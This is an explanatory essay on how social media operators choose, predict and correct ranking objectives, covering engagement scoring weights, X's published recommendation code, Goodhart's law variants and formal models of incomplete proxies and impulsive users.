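# How far operators can steer the optimising systems they built: social media ranking and other learned objectives

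## What does it mean to steer a ranking system?

A social media feed is the list of posts a person sees on opening an app such as Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. On the large platforms, software selects and orders those posts separately for each user. The *ranking system* is the whole pipeline that collects, scores, filters and orders candidate posts, and the *operator* is the company that builds and runs it. Most ranking systems prioritise posts that the user will probably react to. The industry calls these reactions *engagement*: likes, replies, shares, viewing time and other behaviour that the app records.

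Operators generally say they want people to get something worthwhile from their feeds, but what the feeds promote can look rather different, sometimes even to the operators' own staff. Whether operators could have foreseen this result and whether they could change it now are both questions about control. They arise for any system whose builders set a target and let training determine how to meet it.

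### From time order to ranking

Early feeds needed little explanation. When Instagram launched in 2010, it showed a single stream of photos in chronological order. By 2016 there were so many posts that people were missing 70% of those in their feeds, including almost half of the posts from close connections, according to *Shedding More Light on How Instagram Works* (Mosseri, 2021). Instagram, which Mosseri runs, responded by introducing a ranked feed. Facebook had faced the same problem earlier. In 2013 it told reporters that a user had a median of 1,500 potential stories a day, of which it showed about 300 (Scientific American, *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*).

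These numbers come from companies that also gained from the change. In *Never miss important Tweets from people you follow*, Twitter (2016) said it was introducing a ranked timeline because users were missing posts. The timeline was optional at first, but Twitter planned to switch it on for users within weeks, with a setting to turn it off. In the same announcement, Twitter told brands that their posts had drawn more engagement in tests. It also reported that people using the feature posted and reposted more, although people who opt in to something new may already be keener users. A ranked feed could thus serve both the reader and the business, which makes it hard to tell from outside which one an operator had in mind.

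Time order is still available as an option, and Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* explains where users can find it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that a large platform could go back to offering only time order. He adds in his 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, that time order is not neutral either, because it tends to give even more reach to accounts that already reach many people.

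### What it means to predict behaviour

Ranking does not require machine learning. Around 2010, Facebook used a formula called EdgeRank. It ranked a post higher the closer the user was to its author and the greater the weight given to its type (photos counted for more than text, for instance), and lower as the post aged. According to Narayanan, engineers wrote the rules for closeness and set the weights for post types by hand. A later engineer who wanted to know why photos did well could look up their weight.

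Machine learning replaced most of those judgements with predictions from past behaviour. The training records each pair a description of a post that a user saw (its author, its age, how often the two people interact, whether it contains video) with what the user then did. A *model*, usually a neural network, turns the description into a probability, such as the probability that this user will reply. Its guesses are poor at first. A training program compares each guess with the record, adjusts the numbers inside the network to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of records. Nobody chooses these numbers, called *model parameters*, one by one.

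Facebook (2021) set out the result in *How machine learning powers Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm*. For each post the system estimates several probabilities, Y₁ for a like, Y₂ for a comment and so on, and adds them up into one score:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Each w is a *scoring weight*, a number that determines how much one predicted action counts. The operator can see and set these weights directly, but the far more numerous parameters that produce each Y are hard to edit this way.

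Narayanan explains that these systems predict how a user will engage with a post from how similar users engaged with similar posts. This doesn't require a theory of why people reply or whether they are glad afterwards. The predictions are not very accurate for one person and one post. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. The method is powerful in aggregate because a small tilt towards one kind of post, repeated over millions of feeds, determines what people see.

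### Four levels, from the wish to the effect

Suppose an operator's *intended aim* is for people to find their time on the feed worthwhile. Two posts could appear in one reader's feed. One is her cousin's long account of a first month as a teacher, which she would enjoy and read to the end without commenting. The other is a stranger's claim that cyclists should pay road tax, which would annoy her into replying.

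A platform company's aim may itself be unsettled. Narayanan writes that companies may care about advertising revenue, happy users who keep returning and some civic goals, and the same post may not serve all of these. The people who decide also work in teams, so the company's aim can be a compromise that no single employee would have written down. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey written partly by practitioners, treats how those teams choose and evaluate objectives as an important determinant of what the system does.

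The operator cannot measure worth for each post, so it picks something that it can measure. Say it picks replies, and tells the system to put first the posts with the highest predicted number of them. Predicted replies are now the *specified objective*. They serve as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the aim, and the choice is reasonable on its face: people do reply to things that matter to them, and every post shown yields a fresh observation. But the post about cyclists now beats the cousin's. It would do so even if the model predicted replies perfectly. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* makes the general point that designers choose engagement signals as indicators of value, and that the two will not match in every case. (Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to fail once people target it, concerns what happens when a system pushes hard on such a proxy.)

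The operator then trains the model. The trained model's behaviour tends towards something, here called the *learned objective*, which may differ from predicted replies as the operator understood them. The training records come from an older feed, and people pay more attention to posts near the top. A model that fails to separate the effect of a post's position from that of its content will partly learn to favour whatever the old feed favoured. It may also pick up patterns that nobody asked for. Narayanan recounts that many Netflix users complained of thumbnails apparently matched to their race, with Black users seeing images of minor Black characters. Netflix answered that it did not ask users about race. Narayanan points out that both statements can be true, because an algorithm can reconstruct something close to race from viewing history. In the imagined feed, the model might give high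 scores to posts by quarrelsome authors on any subject, including their holiday photos, even though no line of code specifies this.

Then people adapt. The stranger sees how well his post about cyclists did and writes about dog owners next. Other writers copy him, the cousin posts less, and the new replies are added to the training records. This last level, the *effect after adaptation*, is what the public experiences.

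There is good evidence that creators do adapt. Silverman and Huang (2017), in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, describe posts written to gain reach from the ranking system by goading people into reacting ("LIKE this if you're an Aries!"). Facebook responded with *demotion*, a rule that lowers the score of a class of posts without removing them. Its teams reviewed and categorised hundreds of thousands of posts to train a model to detect the bait. Meta's *Engagement Bait*, the guideline for the rule, exempts requests to share a petition, raise money or help find a missing person, though such requests can be worded much like bait.

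A gap can open at any of these steps, and closing one leaves the others open. A better proxy would help the cousin's post until writers learned to imitate whatever the new proxy rewarded. Cleaner training data would help the model predict replies more accurately, but the post about cyclists would still rank first.

### Choosing, predicting, correcting

To steer a ranking system, an operator needs access to its settings and the ability to choose an outcome, predict whether a given change will produce it, and correct the system when it does not. In practice, an operator can have some of these abilities without the others.

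Operators can easily reorder posts by changing a weight. Suppose the cousin's post has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and the stranger's has a 5% chance of each. With both weights at 1, the cousin's post ranks first, scoring 0.21 to the stranger's 0.10. Raising the weight on replies to 10 puts the stranger's post first, by 0.55 to 0.30. The same change reverses the order in every other feed with similar predictions. But the scores can't be used to predict what people will write over the next month in response.

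Something similar happened at Facebook. In the scoring formula it introduced in 2018, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like, according to leaked documents that Narayanan discusses. In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5. Narayanan presents the high weight only as a potential cause of the harm, and the case does not show how much it contributed. It does show that an operator can have full control over a weight and still predict its effects poorly.

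Poor forecasts are common outside social media too. Software companies often try out a change in an *A/B test*, which compares two versions of a system on randomly assigned groups of users. Kohavi and colleagues (2012) report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were designed to improve. Those ideas covered many kinds of product, so the figure is not a failure rate for ranking changes. Still, each team was forecasting the effect on a metric it had chosen and could measure. Forecasting the effect on an aim that nobody can measure directly is presumably harder.

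The size of a change's effect is hard to predict, as well as its direction. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and lowered the chance that each user would see it. A 10% reduction barely changed the post's reach, while a 20% reduction cut it tenfold. Reach can fall this sharply because a post needs enough people to pass it on at each step, and below some threshold it stops spreading. Narayanan warns that the specific numbers mean little because the simulated network is much simpler than a real one.

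An operator that is poor at predicting the effects of its changes may still be good at correcting them. In 2022 a user outcry forced Instagram to roll back some changes to its feed. The company had misjudged how users would react, but it could see the reaction and reverse the changes that caused it. This kind of correction depends on quick, obvious signs of a problem. If harm builds slowly, or falls on people who do not complain, the operator may be able to act but not realise that it needs to.

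The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, recognised this difficulty in 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that machines must remain under human control because people made them. As evidence, he cited a checkers program that adjusted the weights on its playing rules based on past games and, after 10 to 20 hours, could beat the person who had programmed it. He warned that this kind of automation can leave a machine's designers and operators without "an effective understanding" of much that happens between its inputs and its conclusions.

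The owner of a machine needs both the power to change its course and the information that shows when to do so. Wiener compared lacking this information to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand because the brain no longer receives signals about the body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

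Part of Wiener's warning applies only loosely to ranking. He worried most about machines too fast to interrupt. An operator can usually reverse a change to a feed, though not the effects of posts people have already read. Wiener was also reasoning from game-playing programs and fables, with no record of real operators. His point about missing information applies much better to ranking, because it does not depend on speed alone.

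### Whose wishes count

The discussion so far has treated the operator's aim as the one that matters. Economists and lawyers would ask on whose behalf the operator acts. In a *principal-agent relation*, a principal relies on an agent to do something for it. The agent often knows more than the principal and may have its own interests, while the principal can reward only what it can observe. For example, if a landlord pays a letting agent for each signed lease, the agent will get leases signed but may bring in bad tenants.

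*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) applies this idea to recommender systems, which include feeds. It borrows a definition of alignment from AI research, as a match between a system's behaviour and the values of the principal it acts for. For recommenders, it lists users, system designers and society as the parties whose goals count. These parties can disagree, and they depend on each other differently, since the operator relies on its ranking system while users rely on the operator. When a feed spreads rumours, the ranking system might not be doing what the operator wants, or the operator might not be serving its users, and users can't tell which from the feed alone.

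One of two rival claims is that operators cannot control these systems. *The social turn of artificial intelligence* (Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman, 2021) asks whether it is reasonable to expect a company to prevent the circulation of fake news on a system "that they cannot steer". The paper treats a platform and its users together as a goal-driven agent, and argues that this agent's behaviour is difficult if not impossible to model in advance. The argument is conceptual, and it leaves open whether the organisation running such a system can really control it.

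The other claim is that operators can control their systems well enough and prefer the results they get, because engagement makes money. Narayanan says the most obvious explanation for the slow pace of reform is that it would hurt profits, but he thinks this is only part of the answer. In his view, engineers have "very little" control over the effects of their algorithms.

He suggests that Facebook's engineers left themselves few controls because they wanted to stay neutral between kinds of content and trusted the algorithm to know best what users want. If he is right, the operators' inability to steer is partly their own choice, which makes it harder to decide between the two claims. Telling them apart requires looking at what the operator knew when it made particular decisions, which changes it could have made, and what it did when a change that helped users threatened to reduce engagement.

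## How does a ranking system turn a company's aim into a feed?

Most operators describe their ranking systems only in outline. The main exception is X, formerly Twitter, which published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. xAI, the company behind the Grok language models, published a rebuilt system on 20 January 2026. Elon Musk, who owns X, had promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), but the next major ones came on 15 May and 13 August. Citing TechCrunch, Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the August release was 10 to 15 times larger than the one before and included the weights X gives different signals.

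xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the overview that accompanied the May code, describes the stages of the system. Most of the figures come from people who read the August code, particularly from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author used AI to help read the code.

### One request, from start to finish

When a user opens For You, X's default feed, the system first fetches data about her, such as her recent likes and replies, the accounts she follows and the posts it has already shown her.

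It then gathers a few thousand candidate posts, because scoring every post on X for every request would take far too long. A store called Thunder holds recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts she follows. A machine learning system called Phoenix searches the rest of the network. One part of Phoenix turns the user and her history into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and another part does the same for each post. Phoenix multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Training adjusts Phoenix so that posts she is likely to engage with get high totals. However well a post would have scored, it can't appear in her feed unless Thunder, Phoenix or one of the smaller sources retrieves it.

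The system then uses yes-or-no rules to filter out duplicates, old posts, her own posts, posts she has already seen, subscriber-only posts she can't open, posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and posts containing words she has muted.

Phoenix then predicts what she would do with each remaining post. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, counted 18 probabilities and one other quantity in the January code. By August there were about 60 predictions, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. Some are for unwelcome actions, such as muting the author or reporting the post, and others estimate amounts, such as how many seconds she will spend looking at it. Phoenix bases its predictions for each post on that post and her history, not on the other candidates, so a post gets the same predictions in any batch. X can therefore store the results, and if she refreshes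 within three minutes, she may get a feed built from the same scored posts.

Like Facebook's, the system multiplies each prediction by its scoring weight and adds up the results. Several hand-written rules then alter this score. If the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, the system compresses the score into a narrow range just above zero, which puts the post below all the others. It may also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about 15th or 16th place, to give new accounts some exposure.

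To keep one author from filling the feed, the system multiplies the score of each further post by the same person by a smaller number. With the settings that Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists, a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25, the multiplier for an author's nth post is:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

The best-placed post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and no post falls below 25%.

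The system also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts she does not follow by 0.75. In the August code, it applies the same discount to replies and reposts from accounts she does follow, so only those accounts' original posts are exempt. A last adjustment detects similar posts and makes the feed more varied, which lowers its total score somewhat.

The system selects 50 posts but shows only 35, because some may fail a final check. Separate classifiers label posts, for example as spam, and visibility rules use these labels to determine whether to show a post, cover it with a warning or drop it. X applies 26 fewer checks when the user follows the author, so a post can reach its author's followers and nobody else. A classifier that catches nearly all spam will also catch some innocent posts. Losing a stranger's post matters little to the user, but she has asked to see posts from the accounts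 she follows.

Advertising can change the order again. The default ad module separates posts that are safe to place next to an ad from those that are not, then rearranges them so that ads appear beside safe posts. A post's final position depends partly on what advertisers will accept, not just on the user's predicted behaviour.

### A worked example

The scoring step is simple enough to do by hand. The table shows the calculation for two posts, using three of the weights reported for August 2026 and invented probabilities.

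| Predicted action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.060 |
| Score | | | 0.170 | | 0.285 |

Post B ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like Post A. If the operator cuts the weight of a reply from 5 to 1, Post A ranks first instead, with a score of 0.130 to Post B's 0.125. The order changes at a reply weight of about 1.17.

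The rules that follow the formula can also reverse the order. In August, X added a bonus of 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. If this bonus applies to Post A but not Post B, Post A's reply weight becomes 20 and its score rises to 0.32, above Post B's 0.285. Post A also ranks higher without the bonus if Post B comes from a stranger who already has a higher-scoring post in the same batch, because Post B's score then falls to 0.285 × 0.75 × 0.625, or about 0.134.

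The mutual-follow bonus shows how an aim becomes a number. Someone at X apparently wanted more conversation between people who know each other, and the setting available to adjust was the weight on replies. The bonus therefore barely helps a friend's post that the user would enjoy without replying.

The model's errors affect the ranking more when it predicts negative reactions, such as reports, which X weights at −234. If Phoenix estimates a 1 in 2,000 chance that the user will report Post B, the post loses 0.117 points and drops to 0.168, just below Post A. If Phoenix estimates 1 in 4,000, Post B loses half as much and stays on top. X's staff chose that weight, but the order of the two posts depends on whether a neural network can distinguish between two very small probabilities.

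### How the weights changed between 2023 and 2026

Social Media Today described the positive weights of 2023 in plain language, and *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* (Partridge, 2026) adds the negative ones. The table's entries for August 2026 follow Foreground Digital's list.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | not listed |
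| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote, or share by direct message | not listed | 5 |
| Following the author | not listed | 4 |
| Opening the author's profile | 12, if the user then likes or replies to a post | 0 |
| Clicking on the post or its conversation | 11, if the user then likes or replies; 10, if the user stays two minutes | 0.4 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Not interested" | −74, shared with muting and blocking | −43.2 |
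| Muting the author | −74, as above | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | −74, as above | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

Other readers give the August figures some support. Social Media Today, citing an analysis by Truman Dickerson of Business Insider, reports the same positive weights and, after rounding, the same negative ones. The ratios in *A Like Is Worth 0.5* also match. In a guide updated in October, Partridge still maintains that xAI has published no table comparable to Twitter's, which is hard to reconcile with these accounts.

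The weights in the table can't by themselves show that X's values shifted from public conversation in 2023 to private sharing in 2026. Social Media Today draws roughly that conclusion when it says the system is now mainly focused on driving shares. But according to Foreground Digital, a comment in the source file explains that each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often people take it. People rarely copy a link, so the probability of that action is tiny and needs a large weight to have any effect on the score. In the worked example, likes contribute five times as many points to Post A as link copies do, even though the weight for likes is 40 times smaller.

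The formula applies the report and like weights to the probabilities that a particular user will report or like a post, not to the number of reports or likes the post has received. The probability of a report may be close to zero for one user and higher for another. After the August release, people misunderstood these weights in a similar way. They divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* acknowledges that coordinated reports could still hurt a post in other ways, such as through moderation or by entering the training data.

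A weight's effect depends on units as well as frequency. In August, a reply has a weight of 5, while viewing time has a weight of 0.004 per predicted second. A prediction of 50 seconds would therefore add 0.2 points, as much as replies add to Post B. This assumes that the model's output enters the formula in seconds, without rescaling.

Only the ratios between weights affect the order, since doubling every weight would double every score. The weight on a reply was 27 times the weight on a like in 2023 and 10 times in August 2026. Even this comparison is rough, because X also replaced the model that supplies the probabilities. If the new model gives systematically higher probabilities of a reply, replies could be as influential as before despite their smaller weight.

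Both columns are snapshots. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that Twitter had already updated its file of weights once since the release. X can change the weights in the May 2026 code without deploying new software, according to an outside reader's walkthrough that has the same title as xAI's overview, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026).

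### What the transformer replaced

A *feature* is a piece of information that a machine learning model receives as input. A feature is *hand-engineered* when engineers decide that a quantity matters and write the procedure for calculating it, as they did for Facebook's old measure of closeness between two users.

According to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, Twitter's 2023 system used hundreds of inputs designed by engineers. Engineers also built separate components to describe users and their relationships, including three that Partridge describes. Real Graph estimated how likely one user was to interact with another, Tweepcred calculated a user's reputation from the network of interactions, and SimClusters grouped users into about 145,000 communities. A neural network with about 48 million parameters then ranked the candidates. The network learned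 how to weigh its inputs, but people had chosen most of them.

Phoenix uses a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind modern language models. xAI adapted the design from Grok-1, an earlier language model whose code it had released. Just as a language model learns which earlier words help to predict the next one, Phoenix learns which of a user's past actions help to predict how she will respond to a new post. If people who reply to two football accounts late at night tend to reply to a third, training can capture the pattern without an engineer defining "football fan" or "late at night".

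Musk announced in October 2025 that X was aiming for "deletion of all heuristics", or hand-written rules of thumb, "within 4 to 6 weeks". xAI claimed slightly less when it published the code in January, writing in the overview that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That wording was still there in May.

The claim about features is plausible if it refers only to how the model judges relevance, and elsewhere in the overview xAI rules out manual feature engineering only "for content relevance". Taken literally, the claim is harder to defend. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found that the May code fetches a mutual-follow score for each request. Somebody chose to base that score on the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap between two groups by their combined size. The score may be used by another part of the system, though, and not by the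 transformer. People must also decide which actions go into a user's history and how far back it reaches. According to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, xAI did not publish the code that builds this history.

The claim about heuristics holds up less well. According to helloai, the May code lacked several of the hand-set boosts from 2023 but kept a minimum length for videos. By August, the code contained all the adjustments in the worked example, along with the lift for small accounts and the rules on visibility. The discount for strangers' posts is still 0.75, and the multipliers for an author's successive posts are still 100%, 62.5% and 43.75%, as in the earlier Twitter code that *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* analysed. X replaced the model that makes the predictions but kept these values, which somebody had picked to correct the old model.

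Such rules remain for good reasons. Phoenix scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so its scores can't account for the same author having written eight of them. It also learns from what users have done, so it has little data on an author whom hardly anyone has seen. Other rules come from outside the company, such as legal requirements, which the model can't learn from data on likes and replies. The August code includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations, and a comment in the code quotes the relevant law.

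People used to decide which facts about a user and a post matter and how to combine them, but the model's parameters now determine this. Under the 2023 design, an engineer who thought that reputation scores were unfair to newcomers could remove Tweepcred. A transformer trained on the same behaviour may learn something similar to reputation, because posts by well-known accounts get more replies, but it will be spread over many parameters, with no single entry to delete. The engineer can retrain the model on different data or add a rule that raises newcomers' scores after the model has produced them. X's boost for small accounts is such a rule, and it works even if nobody knows why the model scored those posts low.

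This makes the operator's control coarser in one respect, because it is easier to discount all posts by strangers than to change how the model judges a particular kind of stranger. But X now uses about 60 predictions, compared with the roughly 10 that Twitter weighted in 2023, so it can reward or penalise behaviour that the old formula did not distinguish, such as muting an author as opposed to blocking one.

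### Where the operator's hand enters

The operator still makes decisions at five points in a system like this, whatever kind of model it uses:

- Training labels: people define the behaviour that the model learns to predict. Twitter's 2023 model did not simply predict clicks on a conversation. It predicted clicks after which the user liked, replied or stayed for at least two minutes, presumably because a click alone can mean curiosity or a slip of the thumb. A different definition would have produced a different model from the same users.
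- Scoring weights: the operator can change these without retraining anything.
- Filters and other rules: these remove posts or change their scores regardless of what the formula produced. In 2023, Twitter doubled or quadrupled the scores of posts by paying subscribers, according to Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* That rule served the company's subscription business, and no prediction about the reader came into it.
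- Candidate sources: the operator decides where to look for posts and how many to take from each place. Twitter's 2023 system considered about 1,500 candidates per request, on average half from accounts the user followed and half from elsewhere. Changing that split would change the feed even if every weight stayed the same.
- The launch metric: the operator chooses the measurements that decide whether a change goes live after an A/B test. Messing found that Twitter's code recorded some metrics separately by political party, possibly as a check before launches, but the code does not reveal what result would have stopped one. The launch metric can matter more than any single weight, because it governs all the other decisions over time. If a company keeps only the changes that increase viewing time, then after a few hundred tests its labels, weights, filters and sources will all favour viewing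 time, including those that somebody first chose for another reason.

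## Why does maximising a measurable stand-in drift from the aim?

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

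*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four kinds of failure covered by the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can occur together, but an operator has reason to tell them apart because a fix for one may do nothing about another.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The *regressional* form comes from random error in the measure. Suppose an operator ranks posts by a score that equals each post's worth to the reader plus a random error. The top posts tend to be ones whose scores were raised by error, so on average they are worth less than their scores suggest. If worth and error are normally distributed with equal variance, a post that scores 2 points above average has an expected worth only 1 point above average.

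Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is mild, since high-scoring posts are still better than the rest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, suggests it is the easiest form to deal with, because a standard statistical correction moves each estimate towards the average. The correction gives the operator a more realistic forecast, but it changes the order of posts only if some scores are less reliable than others, as new authors' scores probably are.

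The *extremal* form appears when an operator pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Among posts with up to 20 replies, more replies may well mean a better conversation, but a post with 5,000 replies is more likely to be a row. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp, with no sign of it in the ordinary range.

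In the *causal* form, the operator's action breaks the link between proxy and aim. Close friends reply to each other often and also enjoy each other's posts. If the app adds a one-tap "Congratulations!" button, replies increase but the friendships don't change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar hypothetical example for language models, in which training on a score that favours long answers makes answers longer but no better.

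Ranking items by a measure can break the link between that measure and the aim. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) recounts the MusicLab experiment, in which participants evaluated songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by past downloads, early favourites became more visible and gained still more downloads. A song's popularity varied widely between identical settings, and was poorly predicted by its quality, which the researchers had measured in a control condition.

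The *adversarial* form involves other people with goals of their own, such as those who post engagement bait. An operator can also cause it by paying for the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A platform that paid creators per reply could expect some of them to reply to themselves from second accounts. Better statistics help only for a time, because the people gaming the measure can adapt to the correction.

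### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

A proxy can do damage even if it measures something valuable perfectly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The attributes depend on the same limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine optimises it as far as it can.

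Their illustration is a feed whose designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. These compete for users' attention and for space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly to measure, and well-being is extremely difficult. When the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls. Whichever two attributes the designer chooses, the feed eventually becomes worse than it was at the start.

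In a version with two attributes, an operator divides one unit of effort between a measured attribute, m, and an unmeasured one, u, so that u = 1 − m. The true value is √m + √u, so extra effort on either attribute adds less the more effort it already gets. The proxy is √m alone.

| m | u | Proxy (√m) | True value (√m + √u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 1.38 |
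| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 1.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Here m can stand for conversation, which the operator measures by counting replies, and u for the quiet enjoyment readers get from posts like the cousin's account of her first month as a teacher. The operator starts at m = 0.1. Until m reaches 0.5, every change that raises the proxy also raises the true value, and a careful survey of users would confirm the improvement. Early success may therefore mean only that the operator had been neglecting what the proxy measures, so it does not show that the proxy is sound.

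By m = 0.9 the proxy has tripled and the true value is back where it started. The final step, from 0.9 to 1, adds only 0.05 to the proxy but lowers the true value by 0.26, more than the operator gained in reaching 0.5. A team that pursues the last small improvements in a metric may be doing the most harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The first is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, as u does here. The second, their main theorem, assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually takes the true value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the small example u cannot go below zero, so the true value stops falling at 1.

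The theorem describes where a machine ends up if nobody stops it, but not how long that takes. A real feed may be far from the point where gains turn into losses, and only experiments on live feeds can show how far it has drifted. Some improvements also involve hardly any trade-off. Removing duplicate posts, for example, probably helps with everything the operator cares about.

The model allows two remedies. The first is to make the machine leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any rise in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult when the omitted attributes are many or unknown. It can also rule out useful changes. In the small example, all the effort is already in use, so m could not rise at all.

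The second remedy is to keep revising the objective. The operator targets whichever attributes matter most at the margin, lets the machine run briefly, then reconsiders. At m = 0.1, a little more m is worth three times as much as a little more u, so the operator should target m. At m = 0.5 they are worth the same, so it should stop targeting m. This works only if the machine does not needlessly reduce the omitted attributes and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The operator must also know how much each omitted attribute matters at every stage. Wiener's factory owner went bankrupt without similar information, and the operator may lack it too, since it probably omitted those attributes because they were hard to measure.

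### The same problem in employment

Economists studied a version of this problem long before anyone applied it to feeds. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They showed that a bonus for the measurable tasks can draw effort away from the others, and that the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus.

The numbers above illustrate their reasoning. Suppose a worker will put in one unit of effort for a fixed wage and does not care how she divides it. Her employer can ask for an even split and get a value of 1.41. If the employer adds even a small bonus for m, she does best by putting all her effort into m, and the value falls to 1. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores are a familiar example.

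The solution does not carry over easily to ranking, because a ranking system without an objective has no basis for ordering posts, whereas an employee on a fixed wage may still do her job conscientiously. The result applies more directly to the operator's own employees. If their promotions depend on viewing time, they have little reason to protect anything else, whatever the company's stated aim.

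*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares specifying an AI system's objective to writing a contract. People leave gaps in contracts because covering and enforcing every contingency is impossible or too expensive, and AI designers face similar obstacles. The paper argues that a perfect specification is routinely unattainable, so researchers should assume gaps will remain when they design systems.

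### Why more data on behaviour may not help

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why studying users more closely can fail to close the gap, even for a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The guest may want another bowl, or may hope that somebody will take the chips away.

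Their model divides each user into two decision-makers. The impulsive one, *system 1*, reacts to the item on the screen and goes straight on to the next if it likes what it sees. The reflective one, *system 2*, decides whether to open the app and whether to continue when system 1 loses interest. The model counts only system 2's preferences as what the user really wants.

Suppose that each item is worth 3 units to the reader while she is still interested, and takes time that she could have used to gain 1 unit elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, there is a probability p at each item that impulse carries her on to another. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. On average she sees 1/(1 − q) items that she wants, followed by p/(1 − p) that she would rather have skipped:

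Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = 2/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

| Feed | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 items | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 items | 3 |
| Much more moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 items | 1 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 10 |

An operator that sees sessions lengthen from two items to five cannot tell whether it has raised the reader's benefit from 4 to 10 or cut it to 1. Observing a million more sessions would make the operator more certain that the average is five items, but would not show whether the benefit had risen or fallen.

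If the operator keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions reach six items at p = 0.8, where the reader's net benefit is zero. Beyond that point she stops opening the app, so the operator sees its metric climb steadily and then collapse as users go "cold turkey". In this example, engagement is highest when the feed gives the reader no net benefit.

Watch time can be a poor measure of what a viewer wants even when she isn't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos can keep her watching longer than one short video that would have answered her question.

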